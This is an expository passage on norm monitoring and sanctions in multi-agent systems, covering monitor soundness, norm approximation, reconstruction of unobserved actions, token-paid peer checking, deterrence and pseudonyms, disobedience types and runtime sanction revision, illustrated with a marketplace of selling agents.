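A monitor is *sound* for a norm if every violation it reports is real, and *complete* if it reports every real violation. The marketplace's monitor is sound but not complete. It is sound because the true run is always among the candidates, a property Bulling and colleagues call correctness. If every candidate breaks the norm, the true run must break it too.

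An incorrect monitor may report an innocent seller. Suppose a carrier's scanner misreads the barcode of a safe new kettle as that of the recalled model. When Alder ships the new kettle, the monitor's only candidate is a run in which Alder shipped a recalled one, so it reports a violation that never happened. Even with a correct monitor, the platform could fine innocent sellers if it imposed fines whenever the monitor was indifferent, meaning that only some of its candidate runs contained a violation. It would then catch the private sale but also fine every seller that had kept its kettles.

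Combining monitors can reveal violations that none of them can detect alone. Suppose a norm obliges sellers to ship each paid order or refund it, and one monitor records parcels while another records refunds. If a seller does neither, the parcel records do not exclude a refund and the refund records do not exclude a parcel, so neither monitor can detect the violation by itself. Combining them keeps only the runs consistent with both sets of records, which leaves the run in which the seller did neither. The combined monitor therefore detects every violation of this norm.

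Bulling and colleagues show that checking whether a given combination of monitors is sound and complete for a norm is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their framework does not include the cost of monitors, but Krzisch and colleagues later added a budget for placing them. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado proposed a monitor that selects which of its limited resources to deploy.

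### Replacing a norm with one the monitor can check

If better monitors would cost too much, the operator can change the norm instead. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state of the system. The monitor is imperfect for a norm if its answers are sometimes not enough to tell whether agents have complied. An *approximation* is a replacement norm that uses only questions the monitor can answer. Every violation of the approximation must also violate the original norm. The best approximation misses the fewest violations of the original.

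One example is a speed limit of 60 miles an hour on a road where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. The best norm it can check forbids driving at 80, so drivers at 70 are not fined, but neither is any driver at 60.

Suppose a recall covers kettles made from May to September, but the marketplace platform records only the quarter in which each was made. The platform could ban kettles from the third quarter, or from the second and third.

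| Month of manufacture | Recalled | Ban on third quarter | Ban on second and third quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | No | No fine | Wrongful fine |
| May or June | Yes | Missed violation | Fine |
| July to September | Yes | Fine | Fine |

The method of Alechina and colleagues selects the narrower ban because that ban never punishes an innocent seller. But if the recall covered only kettles made in May, no quarter would fall wholly within it, so the best approximation would forbid nothing.

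For a prohibition, the general method narrows the activation condition and the forbidden action, and widens the expiry condition so that the prohibition ends as soon as it might have expired. For an obligation, it widens the required action and narrows the activation and expiry conditions. For example, if the platform recorded only the date of each confirmation, it would have to accept any message dated Wednesday, which would give sellers until midnight instead of nine in the morning. Cedar's confirmation on Thursday would still be late.

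Alechina and colleagues argue that norm-aware agents must know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. Publishing the narrower ban would help Birch's agent, which would learn that it could sell kettles made in May without risk. The guarantee against unfair punishment also depends on the accuracy of the background facts that link the monitor's answers to the norm. If a clerk entered the wrong quarter for a kettle, its seller could pay a fine it did not owe.

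### Reconstructing actions that nobody observed

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) object that markets such as eBay and Amazon cannot rewrite trading laws to suit their monitors. Their method uses the rest of the evidence to infer some of the actions the monitor did not observe, without changing the norm or what the monitor can observe.

In their example, three robots move between six offices, labelled A to F here. A norm forbids a robot from moving into an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in A, Robot 2 in D and Robot 3 in E.

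1. A camera records Robot 1 moving from A to B. At the same time, Robots 2 and 3 both move to A through corridors without cameras.
2. In the next step, a camera records Robot 3 leaving A for B.
3. The monitor concludes that Robot 3 must have moved from E to A, which Robot 1 occupied when the move began.
4. The monitor knows that Robot 2 could only have moved from D to A or E. Both were occupied, so Robot 2 violated the norm in either case.

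Criado and Such call Robot 3's violation "identified" because the monitor knows the forbidden action. They call Robot 2's violation "discovered" because the monitor knows that a violation occurred but not which one. A monitor that relied only on the recorded moves would have detected neither violation.

Robot 2 had no lawful move, because the robots in the example cannot stand still. Criado and Such stress that their method detects whether an agent violated a norm, not whether the agent is to blame. An agent with only forbidden options may have put itself in that position, or the norm may be badly designed. A platform that automatically fined every discovered violation would punish some agents for something they could not avoid.

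The monitor can reconstruct unobserved actions in two ways. Full reconstruction finds every combination of unobserved actions that fits the evidence and accepts only the actions common to all of them, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Approximate reconstruction is much faster because it considers each agent's possible actions separately. Criado and Such tested it in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the percentage of violations each method detected.

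| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | Reconstruction: identified | Reconstruction: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was practical only in small buildings, where it did about as well as the approximation. In randomly generated scenarios with several norms, it detected about 18 per cent more. The robots chose their moves at random and so did not try to avoid the cameras, but a seller trying to hide a violation would probably leave less evidence.

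The marketplace could apply this reasoning to stock. Suppose its warehouse holds 40 of Birch's recalled kettles on Monday and 37 on Friday, but the marketplace has recorded no sales. If a kettle can leave the warehouse only through a sale, Birch must have sold three privately. But if Birch could also have returned them to the manufacturer, the marketplace should draw no conclusion. If its list of possible actions omitted returns, it would wrongly accuse Birch.

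Criado and Such assume that the monitor has a description of every possible action, that each action has a predictable effect, and that nothing else changes the state of the system. These assumptions are reasonable for robots in corridors but less so for a marketplace, where goods can go missing without any agent taking them.

Incomplete observation also makes it hard to establish that an agent has not fulfilled an obligation. A monitor can confirm that a seller has fulfilled its obligation if it observes the required action. Under the rules of Criado and Such, it can report an unfulfilled obligation only when it knows what every agent did. MaNEA does not require this knowledge and would fine a seller whose confirmation was lost in transit.

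### Paying agents to check each other

The operator owns all these monitors and has to pay for them. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016), the agents do the monitoring themselves in return for tokens, a virtual currency they can use only within the system. The operator pays nothing, and the scheme does not need income from fines.

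Their example is a website that agents post content to. Another agent may check a post before it appears, and the system discards the post if it breaks a norm. On the marketplace, the posts would be product listings, the norm would forbid listings for recalled products, and the sellers' agents would do the checking. The model assumes that a check always finds any violation, and that the checker can supply evidence that others can verify with almost no effort.

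Posting a listing costs one token. An agent that checks a listing and finds a violation receives 1/*b* tokens, where *b* is the probability that a listing is bad. A check that finds no violation earns nothing. The average reward for a check is therefore *b* × 1/*b* = 1 token, the price of one listing.

If *b* is 0.05, the reward is 20 tokens. A seller that checks 20 listings will find one bad listing on average and earn enough to post 20 of its own. Earnings would vary a good deal between sellers, since the chance of finding nothing in 20 checks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

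The number of tokens in circulation has to stay constant. If the platform collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, it would take in 1,000 tokens from 1,000 listings and pay out the same amount if checkers found 50 bad ones. But if they found 60, the platform would add 200 tokens to the supply, and if they found 40, it would remove 200. These differences could accumulate over time. Too many tokens would leave most sellers with plenty, so nobody would volunteer to check, while too few would leave sellers unable to pay for their listings.

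Alechina and colleagues solve this by moving tokens directly between agents, so the total number of tokens never changes. A seller pays its fee to a randomly chosen agent whose balance is below a fixed maximum. When a checker finds a violation, a randomly chosen agent with at least 1/*b* tokens pays the reward.

### Who volunteers, and why

Tokens are useful only for posting, so an agent with many tokens has little reason to earn more. Checking takes effort now, but the agent might not need the extra token until much later. Alechina and colleagues therefore assume a *threshold strategy*, in which an agent volunteers to check if it has fewer than *k* tokens. The system chooses one volunteer at random.

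If everyone uses a threshold of 0, nobody checks anything, and no single agent can gain by changing its behaviour. A better outcome also exists when violations are unintentional (Theorem 1). For any small number ε, if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is a positive threshold *k* that gives an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by abandoning the threshold while the others keep to it. In this equilibrium, agents check every listing and no bad listing appears.

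The paper sketches a proof that treats the agents' balances as a random process. When everyone uses the same threshold, a payment and its reverse are equally likely, and in the long run every possible allocation of tokens is equally likely. In a large system, nearly all these allocations have almost the same proportion of agents below the threshold. An agent can therefore predict how much competition it will face from other volunteers and use that to choose its own threshold. Its best choice rises with the others' threshold, and at some value of *k* the two are equal.

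There must also be a volunteer for every listing. Alechina and colleagues show that there always is one if the average balance is less than *k* − (*k* − 1)/*n*, where *k* is the threshold and *n* is the number of agents. With a threshold of 5 and 1,000 agents, this means an average below 4.996 tokens.

Perfect enforcement is not always worth its cost. Let α be the cost of a check and *C* the harm to the system from one bad listing, in units where a listing is worth 1 to its seller. Checking improves the total outcome only if *C* is greater than (*b* + α)/*b*. If *b* is 0.05 and a check costs 0.1, checking is worthwhile only if a bad listing's harm is more than three times a listing's value to its seller.

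### Deliberate violations

The situation changes when sellers choose whether to break the norm. Suppose a lawful listing is still worth 1 to the seller, but a forbidden one is worth κ, which is greater than 1, if nobody catches it. Theorem 2 states that no equilibrium with perfect enforcement exists in this case. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is such an equilibrium. Every forbidden listing gets caught and is worth 0 to its seller, while a lawful one is worth 1. No seller has a reason to post a forbidden listing.
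2. Checkers then have nothing to find and earn no tokens. A volunteer does better to claim that it has checked the listing and save itself the effort.
3. Without real checks, a seller can post a forbidden listing and gain κ instead of 1. Sellers therefore have a reason to change their behaviour, so the supposed equilibrium is not one.

The remedy is to check only some listings, and to decide which ones after sellers have submitted them. Alechina and colleagues set the probability of a check at 1 − 1/κ, which is 0.75 if a forbidden listing is worth κ = 4. A seller that posts one then has a 25 per cent chance of gaining 4, so its average gain is 1, the same as from a lawful listing.

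At this rate of checking, sellers have no preference between lawful and forbidden listings, so nothing yet fixes how often they violate the norm. The designer chooses a tolerable share of forbidden listings, β\*, and sets the reward for finding one at 1/β\* tokens. The system then keeps a record of the actual share, β, and adjusts the probability of a check:

probability = 1 − β\* / (βκ)

If κ is 4 and the target is 5 per cent, the rule works as follows.

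| Share of forbidden listings so far | Probability of a check | Average value of a forbidden listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.5 |

When the violation rate is below the target, violations become profitable and sellers commit more of them, whereas above the target lawful listings pay better. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that it is perverse for a system to encourage violations, but checkers need violations to find. By their Theorem 3, a threshold equilibrium exists here as well, under the same conditions as in Theorem 1, with violations at exactly the target rate. Out of 1,000 listings, 50 would be forbidden, and about 12 of those would escape a check and appear on the site.

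In theory, a designer can make the target as small as it likes, but a target of 0.1 per cent would require a reward of 1,000 tokens. The designer also has to know what a violation is worth to a seller. If the platform assumed a value of 4 when the true value was 10, sellers would stop preferring to list forbidden items only when 90 per cent of listings were checked. By the formula, this would happen when 12.5 per cent of listings were forbidden, two and a half times the target.

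### Simulations, newcomers and collusion

The theorems require "enough" agents without specifying a number, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to estimate it. They used an average of two tokens per agent, a threshold of 5, and a 20 per cent chance of a bad post, which makes the reward 5 tokens. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the theoretical prediction for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as great, which the researchers thought might still be tolerable. Even from an extreme start, with every agent holding either 0 or 9 tokens, the system settled down after about five rounds per agent.

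They also tried taking one token from each of five agents to pay a reward, instead of taking all five from one. More agents then ran out of tokens, but none suddenly lost a large number. A marketplace with a reward of 20 would probably need this version. At an average of two tokens per agent, the theory implies that only about one agent in 3,300 holds 20 or more, so a group of 1,000 sellers would often include nobody who could pay the whole reward.

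All the simulated agents followed the threshold strategy, so the results show that the token supply is stable, but not that agents would choose to check. They might not, because fees go to random agents, so a seller receives tokens even if it never checks anything. A rough calculation with the simulation settings suggests that such a seller could afford about 59 per cent of the listings it wanted to post, compared with 68 per cent for a seller that used the threshold. Checking would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than about a tenth of the value of a listing. Alechina and colleagues require only that it cost less than the full value, and their proof sketch does not discuss sellers that get tokens only from fees.

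For Elm's pricing script, which cannot check listings, this income is an advantage because it allows the script to keep trading.

Agents can join and leave at any time. Newcomers start with no tokens. Otherwise, a seller could gain by spending its free starting balance, leaving and returning under another name. If an agent fails to post or pay when its turn comes, the others assume it has left. When the number of agents changes a lot, the system multiplies every balance by the same factor to restore the average balance. If 1,000 newcomers joined 1,000 agents that had two tokens each, the average would fall to one, and the system would double all balances.

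Alechina and colleagues also consider groups of agents that cooperate to cheat. Every agent keeps a record of all balances, and the system stops if the records disagree, so a group gains nothing by lying about them. Members of a group cannot lend each other tokens, because the system has no procedure for loans. Two sellers might still agree that one will post a bad listing for the other to find. But the system picks the checker and the payer at random, and the researchers argue that the group would be as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

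These arguments apply to agents that want to gain something. A single agent that only wants to do damage can shut the system down by lying about a balance. The researchers suggest Byzantine agreement, an established technique that lets computers agree on a record as long as fewer than a third of them are malicious. It can tolerate more malicious computers if cryptographic signatures are available. The researchers believe the rest of the design would cope reasonably well with irrational agents, but they have no formal proof.

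### Accidents and deliberate violations together

A real marketplace would have both sellers like Elm, which unknowingly list recalled products, and sellers like Birch, which do so for profit. The 2016 paper analyses accidental and deliberate violations as separate games and does not consider a population with both, so what follows is an inference from its model.

Suppose accidental violations make up a steady 5 per cent of listings and the reward is 20 tokens. If checkers check every listing, Birch gains nothing by posting a forbidden one. In the proof of Theorem 2, checkers then find no violations and stop working. Here they still find Elm's mistakes and earn an average of one token per check, so the second step of the proof fails and perfect enforcement may be possible. Showing that it is possible would require proving a version of Theorem 1 for the mixed population.

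The argument holds only while the mistakes continue. If merchants fixed their scripts and the mistake rate fell to 1 per cent, a check would earn only 0.2 tokens on average, and the platform would have to raise the reward to 100. If the mistakes stopped, Theorem 2 would apply again.

It also depends on checkers not knowing whose listing they are examining. In the paper's scheme, posts carry their author's signature, so a checker that noticed Birch's perfect record could approve Birch's listings without looking at them and save its effort for Elm's. Birch could then safely list recalled kettles. The platform could prevent this by hiding the seller's name until the checker had given its verdict, as long as the listing itself did not reveal who the seller was.

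All these results assume rational monitors that understand the norm well enough to recognise a violation, know what tokens are worth to them, and can predict how many others will volunteer. An agent like Elm's meets none of these requirements. The guarantee of a volunteer counts every agent whose balance is below the threshold, whether or not it can check. If those agents were mostly pricing scripts, a listing might go unchecked even though the average balance was low enough. The basic model also gives every agent the same costs and patience, although Alechina and colleagues say that they could extend it to several types of agent.

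The scheme covers only norms that forbid a single action or its result. Sellers could use it to keep recalled kettles off the site, but not to enforce the duty to confirm within 48 hours, because a missing confirmation gives them nothing to check.

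## Choosing a sanction when agents may be ignorant or may leave

Once a monitor detects the sale of a recalled kettle, the platform can fine the seller, publish the violation, refund the buyer at the seller's expense or close the seller's account. Some of these measures depend on what the selling agent can understand, while others work on any agent.

### What a sanction can do

A sanction can serve five purposes:

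- *Deterring:* an agent that foresees the sanction decides not to violate the norm.
- *Teaching:* an agent that has received the sanction changes its later behaviour.
- *Repairing:* the sanction makes good the harm, for example by paying for a refund.
- *Informing:* other agents learn of the violation and can avoid the violator.
- *Removing:* the violator loses access to the system.

Birch's agent knows the norms and compares profits with fines, so a fine can deter it. Elm's pricing script neither knows the norms nor learns from experience. Some agents fall between these two. Suppose another seller, Maple, uses an agent that has no representation of norms but tracks its average profit on each product and drops products that lose money.

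| Purpose | Birch (knows the norms) | Maple (learns from profits) | Elm (does neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | If the expected loss exceeds the gain | No | No |
| Teach | Corrects its estimate of the risk | If the fine counts against the product | No |
| Repair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inform others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove | Until it returns under another name | Until its merchant opens a new account | Until its merchant opens a new account |

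Maple's agent cannot foresee a fine, so it sells recalled kettles until it receives one. If one sale in ten leads to a fine of 500 euros, the first fine comes on average at the tenth sale. At a profit of 10 euros a kettle, the agent's average profit per kettle is then well below zero, and it drops the product. Because it has learned only that kettles lose money and doesn't know about the ban, it will keep avoiding kettles after the platform lifts the recall, and it will sell recalled toasters until it receives a fine for those too. If the platform instead sends the merchant a single bill at the end of the month, the agent learns nothing, because it cannot connect the loss with a product.

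Agents that run on language models can have a similar problem, because they may not remember a fine in the next session. They learn from the fine only if the merchant's software stores a note about it and adds the note to later prompts.

Publishing a violation works by informing buyers, so it doesn't depend on the seller understanding the norm. But it may not improve the seller's behaviour. For example, Elm's script might respond to falling sales by cutting the price of the kettle instead of correcting the violation.

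Sanctions that correct or repair need not involve a threat. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory plant where agents fill bottles with yoghurt or milk. A "valve agent" estimates how fast each liquid flows. If its bottles are too full or too empty and its rating drops below a threshold, the agent in charge of the filling station orders it to adjust the estimate. After three consecutive violations, the station's agent orders a cleaning procedure, since residue may have blocked the valve. After five, the plant stops sending orders to that station and calls a human to repair it. The plant can do this because one operator controls its agents. A marketplace cannot adjust Elm's script, and the closest it can come is to take down the listing.

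### The deterrence condition

Suppose a violation earns an agent a gain *g*, the platform detects it with probability *p*, and the sanction costs the agent *s*. The agent expects to lose *p* × *s*, so the sanction deters it if

*p* × *s* > *g*

If the gain is 10 euros and the platform detects half of all violations, the fine must exceed 20 euros. At exactly 20 euros, the agent breaks even on average. At 25 euros, it loses an average of 2.50 euros per violation. If the platform detected only one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed 100 euros.

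Yan and colleagues mention an agent model by Fagundes and others that makes this comparison, weighting the penalty for a violation by the probability of detection. The agent's decision depends on its own estimate of that probability. If Birch's agent believes that the platform detects only a fifth of violations, a fine of 25 euros will not stop it, even though the platform actually detects half.

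Wrongful sanctions also weaken deterrence. If the platform fines sellers that comply with probability *q*, obeying the norm has an expected cost, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *s* > *g*. With *q* at 0.1, the fine in the example must exceed 25 euros instead of 20. If the platform fined honest and dishonest sellers equally often, no fine would be large enough.

Slavkovik and colleagues warn that agents ignore a norm with a weak sanction, but that an excessive sanction, such as executing people for walking on the grass, harms the society the norm should help. Very large fines are therefore hard to defend as a response to uncertainty about what agents know or whether they will stay, particularly when some of the agents that pay them could not have known about the norm.

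### Leaving and returning

The calculation also assumes that the agent pays. Suppose that a seller can abandon its account when it receives a fine and open another for 5 euros. It will do so whenever the fine is more than 5 euros, so its loss is the fine or the cost of a new identity, *c*, whichever is smaller. The condition for deterrence is now

*p* × min(*s*, *c*) > *g*

With a gain of 10 euros and detection at 0.5, the seller's expected loss is 2.50 euros, leaving an average profit of 7.50 euros whether the fine is 21 euros or 21,000. Perfect detection would not deter the seller either, because the seller would still gain 10 euros and lose only the 5 euros a new identity costs. With detection at 0.5, the platform has to set both the price of a new identity and the fine above 20 euros to deter the seller.

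The cost of a new identity includes the value of whatever the seller gives up with the old one. If Alder's good rating will bring in another 200 euros of profit, Alder would lose about 205 euros by starting again. A seller that opened its account yesterday would not lose a rating by doing the same.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how free name changes affect cooperation. In its model, a large number of players meet in random pairs each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take new names for free.

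If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken this convention in the previous period. Players would not gain by cheating, and the average score would be close to the maximum of 1 point. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take 2 points and return as a newcomer, and everybody will cooperate with them. Players could instead agree that a single act of cheating ends all cooperation for good. This works in theory, but one player pressing the wrong key would end cooperation for everyone.

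A more stable convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. Average earnings per period are then

1 − α / (2 − α)

Suppose a tenth of the players leave in each period and mistakes are very rare. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. A newcomer earns about −0.05 points in its first period, and an established player earns about 1.06, a difference of 1.11. A player that cheats another established player gains 1 point at once. It has a 90 per cent chance of staying for the next period, when it will earn 1.11 points less by starting again as a newcomer. Its expected loss is therefore also 1 point, and it has no reason to cheat.

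Average earnings in this example are 0.947 points, about 5 per cent below the maximum. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. A name is worth keeping only if established players earn sufficiently more than newcomers, and transferring earnings from newcomers to established players creates that difference with the least waste. Limiting newcomers to small sums at first is more wasteful, because nobody receives the earnings that newcomers give up.

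Such dues exist in practice. Friedman and Resnick cite a report on people who traded cards for the game Magic online, where the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return. On eBay, a new seller might have to accept lower prices. Honest newcomers face these terms because other traders can't rule out that they are old offenders.

In the model, mistakes are occasional slips by players who know the convention. Elm's script makes the same mistake every time, so it is more like the malicious players Friedman and Resnick also consider. Dues would not change the script's behaviour, though they might encourage its merchant to look after the account.

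### Fees, deposits and permanent names

An entry fee makes the dues explicit and lets sellers treat newcomers normally. But a single fee rarely suits everyone. A seller of industrial boilers might gain 1,000 euros from one forbidden sale, and at a detection rate of 0.5 only a fee above 2,000 euros would deter that seller. A shop that earns 10 euros on each kettle would have to sell more than 200 kettles to recover the same fee. Friedman and Resnick conclude that a fee often keeps some players out and still fails to deter the wealthiest.

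A refundable deposit is easier on honest sellers, who get it back when they leave. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits only briefly, because a central authority would have to decide when to keep them, and Internet users often distrust such authorities. A marketplace, however, already makes decisions like this. A deposit can also pay for the refund when Elm sells a recalled kettle, which helps the buyer even though the script doesn't learn from losing the deposit.

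Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier". An intermediary gives each person at most one such name for a particular setting, without learning which name the person uses. They explain the procedure with an envelope:

1. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with a real signature.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
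3. The applicant opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to other players.

In software, encryption replaces the envelope. The intermediary could still guess which applicant holds a new name by matching it with the latest applicant, so applicants should wait a random time before using their names. If players refuse to cooperate with anyone who uses an ordinary name, cooperation returns to the level possible with permanent names.

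The procedure relies on a signature that belongs to a person. A merchant can copy a selling program in seconds, so a marketplace would gain nothing by giving each program its own permanent name. It would have to issue names to merchants and make all of a merchant's programs share one record. Even then, a merchant might get another name by registering a new company.

Permanent names also make expulsion harsher. If Elm could never return, its merchant would have no reason to repair the script. In Friedman and Resnick's model with permanent names, one period of punishment is enough to sustain cooperation. A marketplace could suspend Elm only until the merchant showed that the script could process a recall notice.

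### Responding to the reason for a violation

Slavkovik and colleagues would choose the response according to why an agent broke the norm. They call an intentional violation "disobedience" and distinguish four types.

| Type | Example | Reason and attitude | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Has no justification, hides the violation and wants to avoid the sanction | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
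| Norm exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Justifies the violation and expects no sanction | Waiver, with a record of the violation |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post medical images that a social media site bans as explicit | Openly asks for a change to the norm and accepts the sanction | Sanction, and a record for those who review the norm |
| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds to show that fines do not matter | Gives no reason and wants both attention and the sanction | Sanction, and exclusion from the review of norms |

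Unintentional violations are a separate category. They lead to a milder response and to better information or education.

The architecture processes each event in three tiers:

1. *Monitoring.* The system opens a case, works out which norm instances applied, and checks whether the agent broke any. If information is missing or inconsistent, a "triage" step tries to complete the record. The system waives the sanction at this point if the agent has a valid justification and the enforcement policy allows a waiver.
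2. *Classification.* The system gives every remaining violation exactly one type.
3. *Response.* The enforcement policy determines what happens to violations of that type.

Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the enforcement policy, so a waiver does not erase the violation. The system still records that the taxi with the sick passenger broke the speed limit. If new evidence changes the type of a case, the system records that change too.

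The classifier tests the categories in a fixed order. A violation is unintentional if the agent offered an excuse that the system has validated. It is civil disobedience if the agent announced it publicly, gave a valid explanation, declared a protest and accepted the sanction. It is trolling if the agent announced it publicly, gave no reason, and showed signs of provoking others and seeking the sanction. Any other violation is direct disobedience.

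When Elm's script sells a recalled kettle, the monitor finds a violation, but the script cannot give a reason. If triage cannot find one either, the classifier has to continue without it. The script has given no justification that would earn a waiver and no excuse that would make the violation count as unintentional. It has also made no public announcement, which rules out civil disobedience and trolling. The only remaining category is direct disobedience, so the system treats Elm as a deliberate violator, like Birch.

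The resulting audit would look for weaknesses in the monitoring, although Elm's sale of the kettle was fully visible to the platform. Elm's merchant needed the information that comes with the milder response. Triage might prevent the error if staff contacted the merchant, who could explain that the script has no code for recalls. The architecture allows staff to make this contact but does not require it.

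Birch, by contrast, could try to claim ignorance. An excuse passes the minimum test if it is relevant, fits the agent's account of events, and does not contradict reliable evidence. A confirmation of the recall from Birch's agent would disprove the claim, but if the agent had stayed silent, the claim might succeed. An agent that knows the norm and can invent an excuse could therefore receive a milder response than one that does not know the norm and cannot explain itself.

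The marketplace could reduce both errors by responding to a first unexplained violation with measures that work on any agent. It could take down the listing, refund the buyer from the seller's deposit and write to the merchant, then impose a fine if it happened again. Birch might exploit this leniency once per account, which would be tolerable only if new accounts were expensive.

Slavkovik and colleagues assume that agents can give reasons for their violations. They also treat the institution as infallible, leaving appeals to future work. They did no empirical evaluation, arguing that a small test system would have taught them no more than conceptual analysis. We therefore do not know how often the classifier would confuse agents like Elm's and Birch's.

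They also model the agent's side of the decision. For each pair of options, the agent adds up the reasons for choosing one and, separately, the reasons against choosing the other. An option is acceptable if the weight in its favour is at least as great as the weight against it. In an example with invented numbers, the activists compare open protest with obeying and give protest a weight of 8 in its favour and 3 against, of which the sanction contributes 2. The sanction would have to weigh more than 7 to make protest unacceptable. Better monitoring would not deter these activists, because they announce the violation themselves.

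### Sanctions as separate rules

When a norm has a single slot for its sanction, as in MaNEA, it is hard to make the sanction depend on circumstances. Yan and colleagues designed a language, NPL(s), in which sanctions have separate rules. Each norm names the sanction rules to consider if an agent fulfils or fails to fulfil it. A sanction rule has a condition, a target and a consequence, and several norms can share the same rule.

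In their example, an agent named Alice has three seconds to complete a task. The program runs as follows:

1. Alice misses the deadline, so the program considers the sanction rule attached to the norm.
2. The rule applies unless Alice is in an emergency. She is not, so the program records that she is to receive a fine of 20.
3. This record activates another norm, which multiplies the fine by 10 and gives an agent named Bob two seconds to collect 200 from Alice.
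4. If Bob fails to do so, a further sanction rule calls for his removal from the system.

The emergency condition acts like the waiver in the architecture of Slavkovik and colleagues. The lenient treatment of first violations would also be easy to express. For the duty to confirm a recall, the marketplace might write:

```
norm confirm: recall(P) & seller(A)
  -> obligation(A, true, confirmed(A,P), '48 hours')
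  if unfulfilled: first(A), repeat(A) .

sanction-rule first(A): not warned(A)
  -> sanction(A, suspend_listing_and_notify) .

sanction-rule repeat(A): warned(A)
  -> sanction(A, fine(50)) .
```

The NPL(s) interpreter only works out which sanctions are due. Another agent or program has to impose them, as Bob does with the fine, and somebody would have to remove Bob. The rules also depend on the platform's records, so a seller that returns under a new name, with no warning on file, would receive the lenient treatment again.

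Yan and colleagues base their agents on an earlier model with five capabilities. A Detector notices actions that norms regulate, an Evaluator chooses sanctions, an Executor applies them, a Controller checks whether they worked, and a Legislator changes norms and sanctions that do not work. The yoghurt plant uses only the Detector, Evaluator and Executor, and Yan and colleagues report no measurements of their performance.

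### Revising norms and sanctions at runtime

A series of papers from Utrecht deals with the remaining two tasks, checking whether sanctions work and changing them. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) distinguishes three ways to change a norm. Relaxing it permits more behaviour, strengthening it permits less, and any other change is an alteration.

One of their examples is a road 10 kilometres long with a speed limit of 15 kilometres an hour and a fine of 10,000 euros. The operator wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40. The operator could raise the limit to 20, apply it only in heavy traffic, or end it halfway along the road. It could also keep the limit and cut the fine to 5 euros, so that more drivers would break the limit. The example shows that changing the sanction can have much the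 same effect as changing the norm.

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) describes a system that automates the choice of sanction. The system uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. From data collected at runtime, it estimates how likely the operator's objectives are to be met in each set of conditions when agents obey a norm and when they violate it. If the objectives are met too rarely, the system revises the sanction by one of two methods.

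The *synergy* method considers only whether obedience helps or harms the objectives, not by how much. If it helps, the system tries the nearest untried sanction that should reduce violations, and if it harms, the system tries one that should increase them.

The *sensitivity* method also estimates how large the change must be. Suppose the marketplace achieves its safety objective 90 per cent of the time when sellers obey the ban and 40 per cent when they violate it. If half of them violate it, the marketplace achieves the objective 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 per cent of the time. Each percentage point off the violation rate adds half a point, so reaching 80 per cent requires cutting violations from 50 to 20 per cent.

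The system then uses the agents' preferences to choose a sanction. In an example from the paper, 60 per cent of agents would accept a sanction of up to 2 units to violate the norm, 30 per cent would accept up to 3, and 10 per cent would accept none. Up to 90 per cent might therefore violate the norm with a sanction of 2, up to 30 per cent with a sanction of 3, and none with a sanction of 4. The method would choose 3, because 30 per cent is closer than zero to the required 20 per cent.

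Dell'Anna and colleagues tested both methods on simulated cars on a ring road. There were four sets of conditions: 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. The operator wanted short journeys and few stationary cars. It could choose one of four sanctions for each set of conditions, which gave 4⁴ = 256 combinations. The researchers tried two speed limits and three mixtures of cautious and fast drivers, and counted the steps each method needed to find a combination that met the target.

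| Method | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4.98 |
| Synergy | 14.73 |
| Search among the 10 closest combinations | 31.48 |
| Search among the 20 closest combinations | 36.25 |
| Search among all combinations within a fixed distance | 209.44 |

The three searches that ignored the data needed 92.39 steps on average, but the slowest of them accounts for most of that figure. The sensitivity method was about six times as fast as the fastest of the three. The synergy method was slower than that search in two of the six scenarios. In one of these, where most drivers were cautious and the speed limit was very low, only ten combinations met the target, and all of them required some drivers to break the limit. In one set of conditions, the violation rate had to be between 9 and 17 per cent. Knowing only whether to raise or lower the sanction helped little in finding such a narrow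 range.

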